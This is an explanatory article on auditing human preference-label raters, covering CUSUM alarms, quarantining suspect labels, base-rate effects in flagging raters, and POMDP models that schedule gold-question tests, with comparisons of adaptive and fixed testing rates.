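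When accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, W rises by 0.311 per probe, and the alarm comes after about 6.91/0.311 = 22 probes. When the rater starts to guess, W rises by 0.49 per probe, and the alarm comes after about 14. If one comparison in ten is a probe, the alarms come after about 220 and 140 labels. If a rater works carefully for 800 comparisons and then chooses at random for 200, the alarm would come near the 940th comparison, when most of the random labels would already be in the dataset.

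Lowering the threshold to ln 100 would cut the delay in noticing the fall to 60% from 22 probes to 15, but false alarms could come as often as every 100 probes. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about seven probes of delay in this example. Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations show the same pattern for a related method that assumes a known rate of change. Cutting the probability of a false alarm from 0.56% to 0.056% raised the average delay from 13.9 to 18.6 observations.

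Small declines are much harder to catch. A fall from 90% to 80% would take about 156 probes to notice, or 1,560 labels if one in ten is a probe, even with scores chosen for that change. With scores chosen for a fall to 60%, the auditor might not notice a fall to 80% at all, because W would lose 0.05 per probe on average and keep returning to zero. An auditor who wants to detect both sizes of decline can keep two totals with different scores, but this produces more false alarms.

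A different detection rule won't shorten these delays by much. Veeravalli and Banerjee report a proof that no rule has a shorter worst-case delay than the CUSUM at the same false alarm rate. The proof assumes that results are independent and that the auditor knows the pass rates before and after the change. To notice a lapse sooner without raising the false alarm rate, the auditor has to probe more often or use more informative probes. The table uses hypothetical pass rates to compare four kinds of probe for a rater who goes from careful work to guessing. The threshold is ln 1000, and the scores are fitted to each probe.

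| Probe | Careful rater passes | Guessing rater passes | Probes until alarm | Labels until alarm, at one probe in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold question | 99% | 50% | 4–5 | 45 |
| Repeated comparison | 95% | 50% | 8 | 80 |
| Match with expert, opinion split 90–10 | 82% | 50% | 26 | 260 |
| Match with expert, opinion split 60–40 | 52% | 50% | 8,600 | 86,000 |

Checking how often a rater agrees with an expert can reveal a lapse on items where opinion splits 90–10, but on items where it splits 60–40, it would reveal the lapse far too late to be useful. Gold questions look excellent for this purpose, but a rater who has started to skim may keep passing them.

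### Which past labels to quarantine

An alarm means something has probably changed, but the change happened some time earlier. Discarding all the rater's labels would throw away good ones, while discarding only those made after the alarm would keep the careless labels that triggered it.

The last probe at which W was zero gives a quick estimate of when the rater changed, because the evidence of a decline has built up since then. This estimate can be too early if the rater happened to make a mistake shortly before the real lapse, or too late if they guessed correctly for a while after it.

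Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, replace the single guess at when the change happened with a set of possible times. For each possible time up to the alarm, they test whether the results before it fit good work and the results after it fit poor work. The times that pass form a confidence set. In simulations with an alarm threshold equivalent to ln 1000, they shifted the mean of normally distributed data by one standard deviation. The alarm came about 13 observations after the change, and a 90% confidence set contained 9 to 12 possible times on average.

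For a rater who goes from 90% accuracy to guessing, each probe carries about as much information as an observation in those simulations, so the uncertainty should be similar, at around 10 probes, or 100 labels if one label in ten is a probe. But an auditor will seldom know a rater's accuracy before and after the change so exactly. When Saha and Ramdas gave their method only loose bounds on the two averages, both the delay and the size of the set rose to about 24.

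A later paper by Saha and Ramdas, *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026), removes the need to specify the two distributions. Its method requires only exchangeability, meaning that the results within each period would be equally likely in any other order. The method's outputs include a lower bound on the time of change. Everything before this bound can be treated as unaffected, with a controlled risk of error. Saha and Ramdas suggest that factory operators could use the bound to isolate and inspect products that may be faulty.

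The developer can quarantine labels in the same way. Suppose an alarm comes at a rater's 100th probe, after 1,000 comparisons, and the lower bound falls at the 72nd. The developer keeps the labels from the first 720 comparisons and holds back the last 280 until they are checked. An expert could judge a sample of the clearer comparisons from the quarantined stretch, or other raters could relabel the stretch. Passing a single probe in this stretch doesn't justify releasing the labels around it, because a rater who guesses passes half of the probes.

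These guarantees hold only if the alarm is genuine. The CUSUM eventually produces a false alarm for every rater, and if nothing has changed, there is no change time to estimate. Saha and Ramdas prove that, for detectors of this type, a confidence set containing only times before the alarm cannot guarantee 90% coverage if false alarms count as failures. The auditor should therefore confirm the alarm before deleting anything. Quarantine also depends on the earlier work being honest. If the rater turns out to have sabotaged comparisons while answering recognisable probes correctly, their whole record needs checking.

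### When it is safe to stop looking for a while

While a rater is doing well, most probes only confirm what the auditor already believes. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2011), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control*, asked how many such observations one could skip without greatly delaying detection of a change. Their method uses two thresholds on the probability that a change has already happened. The auditor raises an alarm when the probability exceeds the upper threshold and stops observing when it falls below the lower one. During the pause, the probability rises because a change could occur at any moment, and observation resumes when it reaches the lower threshold again. The auditor can set the upper threshold from the tolerable risk of a false alarm and the lower one from the budget.

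That version requires an estimate of how often raters lapse, but DE-CuSum, Banerjee and Veeravalli's 2012 version, does not. In DE-CuSum, W can fall below zero, and the auditor sends no probes while it is negative. W rises by a fixed amount at each skipped opportunity until it is back at zero, when probing resumes.

Suppose every tenth comparison is an opportunity for a probe and the fixed amount is 0.1. If W is at zero and the rater answers correctly, W drops to −0.405 and the auditor skips the next five opportunities. If the rater answers wrongly, W rises to 1.386 and the auditor uses every opportunity until W is negative again, which takes at least four correct answers. For a rater who keeps answering 90% of probes correctly, the auditor uses about a quarter of the opportunities, or roughly one probe per 38 comparisons instead of one per ten.

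Pausing the probes delays detection somewhat, because a lapse can begin during a pause. In Banerjee and Veeravalli's simulations, using half of the observations before the change added only a small delay, and using a quarter added about six time steps. With one opportunity to probe per ten comparisons, six steps would mean 60 more labels. The added delay stayed about the same however rare they required false alarms to be. Their data followed a bell curve, but each observation carried nearly as much information as a probe does when a rater falls from 90% to 60%, so their delays are a reasonable guide.

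Skipping observations by coin toss did considerably worse, because a coin is as likely to skip a probe when the rater looks suspicious as when they look fine. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) reports a similar result for the version with two thresholds. That version's detection delay stayed within 10% of the delay with full observation, even when it used less than half as many observations.

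A pause in probing is reasonably safe if it has a maximum length and the rater's lapses are unrelated to the pauses. Banerjee and Veeravalli show that without a maximum length, the worst-case delay is unlimited. The scores used here set a maximum automatically, because a correct answer can't push W below −0.405. The second condition would fail if a rater could tell when probing had stopped and chose that moment to stop reading. To choose the length of the pauses, the auditor also needs to know how much a probe is worth compared with the label it displaces, which the method doesn't determine.

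### Why half of the flagged raters may be sound

Suppose a company tests 1,000 raters, of whom 50 are poor, and the test gives the wrong result for 5% of poor raters and 5% of sound ones. It flags about 48 of the 50 poor raters and about 48 of the 950 sound ones, so a rater who fails is as likely to be sound as poor. A pass is far more reliable, since only two or three of the roughly 905 raters who pass are poor.

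People easily confuse the share of sound raters a test wrongly flags with the chance that a flagged rater is sound. *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (2024) sets a cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of credible workers, then describes the workers it flags as at least 95% likely to be spammers. Even if the test caught 95% of spammers, that figure would be right only if at least half of all workers were spammers. In the paper's simulations, random guessers overlap with credible workers, partly because each worker did few tasks, so the cutoff misses many guessers. If a test caught only half of the 50 poor raters in the example, about two-thirds of the people it flagged would be sound.

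The share of poor raters therefore matters as much as the quality of the test, and it varies between projects. *Crowdsourcing for Usability Testing* (2012) reports that researchers manually flagged 14 of 44 crowd workers as spammers, or about 30%. If 300 of the 1,000 raters were poor, the same test would flag 285 of them and 35 sound ones, so 89% of the flagged raters would be poor. The 30% figure comes from one small website test more than a decade ago and can't be assumed to describe today's preference raters, but it shows that 5% isn't a safe assumption either.

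Retesting the 95 or so flagged raters helps a great deal. If the errors in the two tests are independent, about 45 poor raters and two or three sound ones fail both. By Wald's approximation, the second round adds only about 1,000 probes to the nearly 12,000 in the first, because so few raters take it.

The errors may not be independent, though. Suppose 10 of the 48 sound raters failed because their taste differs from the expected answers to the gold questions. They will probably fail a second set of gold questions too, and the company would dismiss about 12 sound raters instead of two or three. The second test should use a different kind of probe, such as repeated comparisons, which a rater with unusual but stable preferences can pass.

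The auditor can also make the first test harder to fail. If the chance of flagging a good rater falls from 5% to 1%, while the chance of passing a poor one stays at 5%, the test flags about 10 good raters instead of 48. By Wald's approximation, the average test lengthens from 9 to 13 probes for poor raters and from 12 to 13 for good ones.

The same arithmetic applies to alarms about change. If 1,000 raters each answer ten probes a day, a CUSUM threshold of ln 1000 permits up to ten false alarms a day across the workforce. If only two raters a day lapse, most alarms could be false.

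The auditor's response to a single flag should depend on how much it would harm a sound rater. Holding back recent labels and sending more probes does little harm, provided the rater still gets paid. Retraining takes some of a sound rater's time, and it can help a poor rater who has misunderstood the guidelines, though probably not one who has stopped reading. Dismissal takes away someone's income, and in the 5% example, half of the people dismissed after one failed test would be sound raters.

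## How does a sequential decision model choose when to test?

With detection rules that pause and resume probing, the auditor has to guess how much a probe is worth compared with the label it displaces. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) lets the auditor calculate this instead. The auditor sets a reward for a correct label and a penalty for a wrong one, and the model uses these values and how raters tend to behave to work out the best times to test. The most complete model of this kind for raters comes from crowd labelling, where every question has a right answer, so it needs changes before it fits preference labels.

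### Inspecting a machine that may have broken

Some of the earliest work on POMDPs concerned machine maintenance, according to Cassandra's *A Survey of POMDP Applications*. A machine's parts wear out where nobody can see them. Each day the manager can keep producing, pay for an inspection or pay for new parts. Daily inspections waste money, but without any inspections a broken machine could make defective products for weeks. Smallwood and Sondik's 1973 paper, *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, uses such a machine to illustrate a general solution method.

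The online exercise *Machine Replacement* puts numbers on the problem and contains all the parts of a POMDP:

- Hidden states: the machine has zero, one or two broken components.
- Actions: the manager can produce, produce and examine the product, stop to inspect the machine and replace whatever is broken, or replace both components without looking.
- Transitions: each working component has a 10% chance of breaking in each production cycle.
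- Observations: an examined product is either defective or sound, and each broken component adds a 50% chance of a defect. The manager learns nothing from a product that nobody examines.
- Rewards: a sound product earns 1, examining it costs 0.25, and replacing both components costs 2.

The manager's belief is the probability the manager currently assigns to each hidden state. One cycle after fitting two new components, the manager should assign an 81% probability to neither having broken, 18% to one having broken, and 1% to both having broken. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible belief. Solving the POMDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count slightly less.

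Monahan (1982) explains in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that the belief contains everything in the machine's history that matters for the next decision. The manager can therefore throw away the log and keep only the probabilities. Monahan also treats Wald's sequential sampling, which stops once the evidence is strong enough, as a special type of POMDP.

Monahan describes a version of the model by Ross in which an inspection always reveals the machine's true condition. As the probability of a fault rises from 0 to 1, the best policy passes through at most four zones: keep producing, inspect, keep producing again, and replace. The second production zone can arise because an inspection is most useful to a manager who is unsure, and one who already expects a fault may do better to take another day's output first. When inspections are imperfect, the best policy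 usually lacks even this much structure. A gold question is an imperfect inspection, since a rater who guesses between two options passes half the time. An auditor therefore can't assume that a simple rule, such as testing above one level of suspicion and dismissing above another, is best.

*Analytical Solution to a Partially Observable Machine Maintenance Problem with Obvious Failures* (2022) presents a version of the machine problem that closely resembles the auditor's. The machine has two hidden working conditions and can also fail visibly, and the manager chooses between production, inspection and replacement. For an auditor, these choices correspond to taking a label, sending a probe and dismissing the rater, and a visible failure corresponds to the rater quitting.

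### The model of a rater

*Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2016) applied this approach to people labelling data on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Before each question, the program decides whether to give the rater a gold question ("test"), give them ordinary work ("work"), or dismiss them and hire somebody else ("boot").

Each of the four hidden states combines one of two skill classes with whether the rater is diligent. A fifth state, which the auditor can see, means the rater has left. The table's accuracies for diligent raters are the averages Bragg and colleagues used in their simulations.

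| State | Chance of a right answer | What can happen after a question |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled and diligent | 90% | Leaves, lapses or stays diligent |
| Unskilled and diligent | 60% | Leaves, lapses or stays diligent |
| Skilled but lapsed | 50% | Leaves or stays lapsed |
| Unskilled and lapsed | 50% | Leaves or stays lapsed |
| Gone | – | Nothing |

Two probabilities control the movement between states. After each question, any rater leaves with probability p_leave. A diligent rater who stays may lapse, with probability p_lapse, so the three possible outcomes for a diligent rater are:

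- leaves: p_leave
- stays but lapses: p_lapse × (1 − p_leave)
- stays diligent: (1 − p_lapse) × (1 − p_leave)

With a p_leave of 2% and a p_lapse of 1%, a diligent rater has a 2% chance of leaving, a 0.98% chance of staying but lapsing, and a 97.02% chance of staying and remaining diligent. A lapse is permanent, and skill never changes. Both probabilities are the same for every rater at every moment, which is a strong assumption. They are also the same after a gold question as after ordinary work, so testing does not affect a rater's behaviour. When the auditor dismisses a rater, the replacement starts out diligent and has a chance of being skilled equal to the share of skilled raters in the pool.

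In this model, the auditor learns about the rater's accuracy only from tests, because it has no answers to compare ordinary labels with. Each question, test or ordinary, reduces the reward by c. An ordinary label also adds 1 if it is right and incurs a penalty P if it is wrong. Since the auditor can't tell which ordinary labels are right, the program uses the expected reward, which depends on the rater's accuracy in each hidden state and on the current belief about those states.

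Bragg and colleagues sort raters into two classes of skill, although real accuracy can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. They considered modelling accuracy as a continuous number, but POMDPs with continuous states are notoriously hard to solve. Dividing the scale into many small bins would make the problem solvable but might be needlessly complex, since raters at 91% and 93% accuracy would probably get the same treatment. With two classes, the program only has to work out which class a rater belongs to, and it can pool all raters' results to estimate the average accuracy of each class. In preliminary experiments, larger sets of states brought insignificant gains and needed much more data.

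### Setting the penalty

Few people could say directly how many points a wrong label should cost. Most could name the lowest accuracy they would accept, and Bragg and colleagues derive the penalty from that figure, a*. A rater whose accuracy is exactly a* should be worth nothing, so that the program gains from anyone better and loses from anyone worse. A rater with accuracy a earns, on average,

a × 1 + (1 − a) × P

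per label. Setting this to zero at a = a* gives

P = −a*/(1 − a*) = a*/(a* − 1)

For a required accuracy of 75%, P is −3. A rater at that level produces three right labels for every wrong one, so the gains and losses cancel. The penalty grows to −9 at 90% and −19 at 95%.

The formula leaves out c, the cost of each question. If c is 0.1 and the penalty is −3, a rater needs an accuracy of 77.5% to break even, so an auditor who pays noticeable fees per question should allow for them when choosing P.

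### Following one belief by hand

Suppose the auditor knows that a rater is skilled and was diligent at the start of a stretch of ten ordinary questions. With a p_lapse of 0.01, the chance that the rater has lapsed by the end of it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096

or about 10%. The chance of leaving doesn't enter the calculation because diligent and lapsed raters are equally likely to leave.

The auditor now sends a gold question, and the rater gets it wrong. A lapsed rater does so half the time and a skilled, diligent one a tenth of the time. Bayes' rule divides the probability of a lapse followed by a wrong answer by the total probability of a wrong answer:

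P(lapsed, given a wrong answer) = (0.096 × 0.5) / (0.096 × 0.5 + 0.904 × 0.1) = 0.35

If the rater also gets a second gold question wrong, the same calculation starts from 0.35 and gives 0.73. The table also shows what the auditor can expect from the rater's next ordinary label when the required accuracy is 75%, ignoring c and the small chance of a lapse between two consecutive tests.

| Test results | Chance of a lapse | Expected accuracy | Expected reward per label |
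|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 86% | +0.45 |
| Right | 6% | 88% | +0.51 |
| Wrong | 35% | 76% | +0.05 |
| Wrong, then right | 23% | 81% | +0.24 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 73% | 61% | −0.56 |

The expected accuracy is 0.9 − 0.4 × (chance of a lapse), which falls to the required 75% when the chance of a lapse is 0.375. Above that, ordinary labels from this rater do more harm than good. One wrong answer raises the estimated chance of a lapse almost to 0.375, and a second raises it far above.

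Comparing the rater with a replacement also helps. If half the people in the pool are skilled, a new recruit has an expected accuracy of 75%. After one error, the current rater's expected accuracy is 76%, so dismissing them would gain nothing and another test makes sense. After two errors it is 61%, and the rater would have to pass three tests in a row before their labels were worth taking again, so a new recruit is the better choice.

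The higher the belief that a rater has lapsed before a wrong answer, the higher it is afterwards. Suppose every tenth question is a test, and a skilled rater has passed all of them for a long time. Someone who guesses passes half the tests, so a pass lowers the belief but doesn't return it to zero. It settles at about 13% just after each test and rises to about 21% just before the next. A single error on that next test would raise it to 58%, well above the limit. Testing one question in six keeps the belief between 8% and 13%, and an error then raises it to 43%. In simulation, the policies that Bragg and colleagues' program computed gave some tests at the start, then tested about one question in six, with extra tests after an error.

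An auditor who dismisses a rater at 73% still believes there is a 27% chance that the rater is diligent. The only loss the model counts from dismissing a diligent rater is the cost of testing a replacement. It leaves out the rater's lost income, although an auditor could account for that by adding a fixed cost for each dismissal.

### What a test is worth

A test is valuable only if its result could change what the auditor does, and a single test of the rater in the example can't. The auditor keeps the rater if they pass, and an auditor who thinks only one step ahead would also keep them if they fail, because their labels would still be worth slightly more than nothing. That auditor would never send the test, because it uses up a question that could have produced a label.

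The test can be worthwhile if a second may follow it. Suppose the auditor plans to send one gold question, to send another if the rater gets it wrong, and to dismiss the rater if both are wrong. For simplicity, suppose that the rater's state doesn't change again and that a dismissal ends the work without a replacement. The first test gives up a label worth 0.45. The rater has a 14% chance of failing it, and the second test then gives up a label worth 0.05. The rater has a 3.3% chance of getting both wrong, and dismissal then saves 0.56 on each comparison the rater would still have done. The plan breaks even if the rater would otherwise answer about 27 more questions.

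The right amount of testing depends on how long raters stay, so a fixed percentage of gold questions won't suit every pool of raters. If one rater in ten leaves after each question, a rater will answer about ten more on average, which is too few for the tests to be worth sending. If only one in a hundred leaves, the tests are well worth sending.

Waiting also makes a test more useful. After 20 untested questions, the chance of a lapse is 18%, and one wrong answer would raise it to 53%, so a single test can now change the decision. The auditor doesn't have to choose an interval between tests in advance, since the best time to test follows from how the chance of a lapse rises between tests.

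A full solution repeats this reasoning over longer sequences of tests, labels and replacements, which is too much to do by hand. Even a problem with only two hidden states has infinitely many possible beliefs, because the probability of the first state can be any number from 0 to 1 (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2013, *POMDP-based control of workflows for crowdsourcing*). Smallwood and Sondik showed how to handle this for problems with a limited number of decisions left. The expected reward of any complete plan is a weighted average of its rewards in each state, so it forms a straight line when plotted against the belief. The best achievable reward at each belief is the height of the highest line there, so a finite set of lines describes the whole solution.

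The number of lines can grow very rapidly as the plan gets longer, so modern programs find approximate solutions. The rater model, with five states and three actions, is small enough for most of these programs. Bragg and colleagues gave their program at most a minute to find a policy.

### Learning how raters behave

An ordinary POMDP requires all its probabilities to be specified in advance, but an auditor starting a new project doesn't know any of them. Bragg and colleagues' program has to learn five numbers: p_leave, p_lapse, the share of skilled raters, and the average accuracy of each class. If it started with no information and experimented freely, it would waste much of the budget and dismiss good raters, who might then give the employer a bad rating.

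The program therefore starts with a conventional fixed policy, which is safe and supplies a steady flow of test results to learn from. In most of the simulations, this policy inserted four gold questions into every 20 and dismissed raters who fell below the required accuracy. Each time the program hires a rater, it chooses at random between the fixed policy and the one it has computed. It almost always chooses the fixed policy until about a quarter of the budget is spent. The odds are even at 40%, and by the halfway point almost every new rater gets the computed policy.

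Learning is hard because the same record can have two explanations. Suppose a rater passes the first five tests and only two of the next five. An unskilled rater with a steady accuracy of 60% would produce this sequence with probability 0.6⁷ × 0.4³ = 0.0018. A skilled rater who lapsed after the fifth test would produce it with probability 0.9⁵ × 0.5⁵ = 0.018, ten times as high. But if the chance of a lapse at that point is well below one in ten, lack of skill is still the more likely explanation. The auditor therefore needs p_lapse to interpret the record, but has to estimate it from records like this one.

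A standard statistical method, expectation-maximisation, breaks the circle by alternating between the two tasks:

1. Start with a guess for each of the unknown numbers.
2. Use the guesses to calculate, for every rater and every question, the probability of each hidden state given the rater's whole record.
3. Treat these probabilities as fractions of a person and count again. The new p_lapse, for example, is the expected number of lapses divided by the expected number of occasions on which a diligent rater could have lapsed.
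4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

Bragg and colleagues apply this method to a hidden Markov model, which describes an unobserved state that changes with fixed probabilities and produces noisy signals, in this case the test results. The method can settle on a poor answer if it starts from a poor guess, so the program runs it once from its previous estimates and once from random values.

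The program also needs initial assumptions about the five numbers. For p_lapse, Bragg and colleagues chose a prior roughly equivalent to having seen one lapse in 20 questions. They call this prior optimistic, and found it important for distinguishing skilled raters who had declined from raters who were unskilled all along. It is optimistic only compared with a prior that assumes no knowledge of the lapse rate. At a rate of 5% per question, 40% of diligent raters would lapse within ten questions, and most of the simulations used a rate one-fifth as high. The program can lower its estimate to match the real records only after a fair number of tests.

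A simpler version of the program sets the accuracies of the two classes in advance instead of estimating them. It counts raters at or above the required accuracy as skilled and the rest as unskilled, and assigns each class the midpoint of its range. With a required accuracy of 85%, skilled raters count as 92.5% accurate and unskilled ones as 67.5%. This version needs less data. It also helps when even the better class in a pool averages below 85%, because the full version might then reject every rater, including the few worth employing.

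### Models that test the question instead of the rater

Most POMDPs for crowd work deal with a different hidden state. Dai and colleagues wanted to know how many people should answer a given question before the employer accepts the majority's answer. In their model, the hidden state includes the right answer and the difficulty of the question, and the actions are to buy another vote or to stop. A person with error parameter γ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability

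½ × (1 + (1 − d)^γ)

Everyone answers the easiest questions (d = 0) correctly and guesses on the hardest (d = 1). In between, people with a higher γ make more mistakes. On a question of difficulty 0.5, a person with a γ of 1 is right 75% of the time and one with a γ of 2 is right 62.5% of the time. The model assumes that everyone tries their best and makes mistakes only because of limited ability or a hard question, so an auditor can't use it to find a rater who has stopped reading.

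Hu and Frazier (2015), in *Bayes-Optimal Effort Allocation in Crowdsourcing*, treat all raters as interchangeable and distribute a fixed number of them over many questions. The hidden state of each question is the probability θ that a rater would give it a positive label. After each answer, the algorithm updates its estimate of θ for that question and selects the question for the next rater. The exact solution is infeasible to compute for realistic numbers of questions, so they compute an upper limit on its performance and provide a practical rule that comes close to that limit.

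Hu and Frazier's hidden state suits preferences fairly well. For the wedding toasts, θ could be the share of people who prefer the funny one. A developer could use such a model to decide which comparisons need more opinions. But one careless rater shifts the estimate for every comparison they label, and a model that treats all raters as alike can't trace the errors to that person. Bragg and colleagues' model does track the rater, but it treats all questions as equally hard.

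### What would have to change for preference labels

Bragg and colleagues state that their method won't work for subjective questions, because gold questions require objective answers. They suggest extending the model to schedule separate validation jobs, in which an independent group checks the work, but they don't develop the idea.

A limited search for papers since January 2025 found none that schedules checks on preference raters adaptively. The closest match is the Prolific experiment by Liu and colleagues, which gave every rater two gold questions regardless of how well they were doing. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the decisions developers face when they collect preference labels, including whether to validate them by agreement between raters or by comparison with the designers' own answers. It finds that developers make these decisions very differently and often don't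 explain them. Its list doesn't include the timing of checks.

Much of the 2016 model could carry over to preference labels, but the auditor would first have to replace the accuracies with pass rates for probes that suit matters of taste. The table shows how much different probes would change the estimated chance of a lapse, which starts at 10% in the worked example. The pass rates are hypothetical, and a lapsed rater passes any of the probes half the time.

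| Probe | Diligent rater passes | Chance of a lapse after one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold question in the worked example | 90% | 35% | 73% |
| Very clear gold question | 99% | 84% | Over 99% |
| Repeated comparison | 95% | 51% | 91% |
| Match with expert, opinion split 90–10 | 82% | 23% | 45% |
| Match with expert, opinion split 60–40 | 52% | 10% | 10% |

A POMDP can include several kinds of test as separate actions with separate costs, as a factory might choose between a quick look and a full inspection. Cassandra remarks that the cheapest inspections are usually the least thorough. An auditor might send a cheap repeated item first and pay for an expert only if the rater fails it. The computed policy would base that choice on the prices and pass rates, provided the auditor has measured the pass rates on careful people instead of assuming them.

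Repeated comparisons fit the 2016 model because it treats lapses as permanent. Whether a rater gives the same answer twice depends on their diligence both times, and the belief describes only their present state, but in this model a rater who is diligent now must also have been diligent the first time. If raters can recover, for instance after a tired evening, a diligent rater may contradict a careless answer from the week before. The auditor would then need to track how far to trust each earlier answer as well as the rater's present state, or repeat only comparisons from periods when the rater was doing well.

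The reward must also be redefined, because a label can't earn a point for being right when there is no right answer. The auditor could instead reward careful labels, whichever response the rater chose. If at least a share η* of the labels must be careful, the same derivation as before gives a penalty of η*/(η* − 1) for each careless one. Requiring 80% careful labels makes the penalty −4, and the auditor should stop taking labels once the chance of a lapse exceeds 20%. In the worked example, one failed repeat would then be enough to suspend ordinary work. Choosing η* is difficult because a developer can rarely tell how much a given share of careless labels damages the trained model.

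A single skill class can't describe a rater who judges recipes well and drug interactions badly. With five subjects and two levels of skill in each, there are 32 possible skill profiles. Including the diligence flag and the state for raters who have left, the model grows from five states to 65. It may still be solvable, but the auditor would need enough tests in every subject to learn how common skill is in each.

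The model also needs an alternative to dismissing raters who have misunderstood the guidelines. In *Self-Improving Crowdsourcing*, Bragg (2018) extended the model to include teaching. In a simulated task with two rules, the program could teach a rule, test whether the rater had understood it, or assign ordinary work, and it adapted the lessons to the test results. An auditor could use the same design when a developer changes its guidelines, for example by sending raters a short lesson before testing them on the new rule.

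The validation jobs that Bragg and colleagues suggest would, like expert re-labelling, check a rater's work without the rater seeing. They would provide evidence no stronger than the expert matches in the table, and weaker if the checkers are sometimes careless too.

Validation also takes time, and the rater keeps working in the meantime. Suppose the result arrives 50 comparisons later and proves that the rater was diligent when they gave the label. At a lapse rate of 1% per comparison, there is a 39% chance that they have lapsed since then, which is above the level at which labels are no longer worth collecting in the worked example. An auditor who relies on validation jobs would therefore have to get results quickly or hold back recent labels until the results arrive.

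## Does adaptive testing beat a fixed rate?

Most companies and researchers who use test items choose a percentage before the work begins and keep to it. Bragg and colleagues compared such fixed rates with their program, which decides when to test each rater. The program did better both in simulations and on real answers, but the real answers could only show how well it screened raters, not whether it detected changes in their work. All the tasks had right answers, as did those in a later Amazon study of testing patterns, so applying these results to preference labels is an extrapolation.

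### Rules that set the rate in advance

In 2016, according to Bragg and colleagues, buyers of crowd labels typically made 10% to 30% of the questions gold. CrowdFlower, then a major labelling platform, put one gold question on each page of five by default and required 80% accuracy. Three research teams had chosen different numbers for the same task of finding relationships between things named in a text. One used 20% gold questions and an 80% pass mark, another 30% and 85%, and the third 13% and 67%. None of the teams explained how to calculate such numbers.

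CrowdFlower's platform, now owned by Appen, still puts one test question on each page by default, according to Appen's *Frequently Asked Questions*. With ten items to a page, that is 10%. Customers can choose another frequency, but Appen's *Guide To: Test Question Settings* warns that they can't change it after the job starts. In guidance from February 2023, the platform Toloka rated 30% as good and anything less as low. *Automated QA, Review & Honeypots*, in the manual for the image-labelling tool CVAT, recommends checking 5% to 15% of the images, or about 30% in very small tasks. Potato, a labelling tool, uses one item in ten as its example.

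A fixed rate also requires a steady supply of gold questions. Appen shows each gold question to a rater only once and advises customers to write 50 to 100 per job. If one question on each page of ten is gold, a rater who labels 2,000 comparisons would need more than 220 gold questions, plus those in the entrance quiz.

How the auditor counts the results matters as much as the rate of testing. Suppose raters must stay at or above 80% accuracy across all their tests so far. A rater who gets 90 of the first 100 tests right and then starts guessing will take about 34 more tests to fall below 80%. If one comparison in five is a test, the rater will have guessed on 170 comparisons by then. A rater who guesses for only the last 200 of 1,000 comparisons will probably never fall below 80%. When a rater does fall below the mark, Appen disregards all their answers, including the careful ones.

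An example in Toloka's documentation avoids this problem by counting only the last ten tests. The platform calculates a first score after seven tests and bars anyone below 75%. A rater who starts guessing after a good record would lose access after about six tests, when three of the last ten answers are wrong. But the rule also bars many good raters. Two errors in the first seven tests give a score of 71%, so a rater who is right 90% of the time has a 15% chance of losing access at the first score. If that rater passes the first score, they would last roughly 75 tests on average before making three errors within ten. A CUSUM with a threshold of ln 1000 takes about 14 tests to detect guessing, but averages at least 1,000 tests between false alarms.

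### Simulated raters

Bragg and colleagues simulated two classes of rater, with accuracies that averaged 90% and 60% and varied somewhat within each class. They required 75% accuracy, so one wrong label cancelled three right ones. The budget was 4,000 questions, including tests. They ran each simulation 200 times with four policies:

- No testing: every question is ordinary work.
- Fixed rule: every 20 questions include a block of four gold questions, and raters below 75% lose the job.
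- Learning program: it moves from the fixed rule to its own policy as it learns.
- Informed program: it knows the true lapse rate, accuracies and share of skilled raters from the start.

They tried pools in which 80%, 50% and 20% of raters were skilled. Without tests or lapses, an average label from these pools would be worth about +0.36, 0 and −0.36 points. The learning program earned significantly more than the fixed rule in all three. Once it had finished learning, it earned points about as fast as the informed program. The statistical evidence for its advantage was strongest in the pool with the fewest skilled raters, where failing to remove a poor rater does the most harm.

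The standard simulations used a lapse rate of 1% per question. Bragg and colleagues also tried 0%, 2% and 4%, and the learning program again beat the fixed rule at all three rates. (The paper's text has 0.2 and 0.4 for the last two, but the figure has 0.02 and 0.04.) The 4% rate was a severe test, because more than half of diligent raters would lapse within 20 questions. At 0%, the fixed rule tested each rater only once, with four questions, and dismissed anyone who got more than one wrong. That test would dismiss only 5% of raters with 90% accuracy, but it would keep 48% of those with 60% accuracy for as long as they chose to stay.

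Under a strict accuracy requirement of about 86%, a wrong label took six points off the score, and only the informed program finished above zero. The learning program lost points while it was still learning, then began to gain, but the budget ran out before it could make up the loss. A small project with high standards might therefore need estimates of rater behaviour from earlier work.

After its opening burst of tests, the learned policy tests about 17% of questions, only slightly less than the fixed rule's 20%, so most of the gain probably comes from better timing. The fixed rule leaves 16 ordinary questions between blocks of tests, so a rater who lapses just after one block can answer all 16 carelessly before the next. The learned policy leaves about five between tests. It also gives extra tests to raters who have just made a mistake, while the fixed rule tests everyone equally.

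These simulations favoured the program because the simulated raters lapsed in exactly the way its model assumes. Bragg and colleagues did not compare it with Wald's test or the CUSUM, which also respond to each rater's results and are much simpler to run. The simulations support adapting to the rater, but they don't show whether a POMDP is worth the extra trouble.

### Real answers, replayed

Bragg and colleagues tested the program on three sets of real answers from Mechanical Turk raters, who had matched a phrase in a sentence to a Wikipedia entry. The LinWiki set contains 3,857 answers from 135 raters, LinTag 3,999 from 149, and Rajpal 8,885 from 143. The researchers knew the right answer to every question, so they could treat any question as gold and simulate what each policy would have done.

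The required accuracy was 85%, which sets the penalty for a wrong label at 5.67 points. The fixed rule gave each rater seven tests at the start, dismissed raters who made more than one error, and never tested the rest again. Each policy could use as many questions as there were answers in the set. The last column gives the share of questions used as tests, which can be calculated from the number of labels.

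| Dataset | Policy | Reward | Labels kept | Accuracy | Questions used as tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinWiki | Adaptive | 1018.2 | 2,656 | 90.8% | 31% |
| LinWiki | Fixed | 481.7 | 2,895 | 87.5% | 25% |
| LinWiki | No tests | −1346.6 | 3,857 | 79.8% | 0% |
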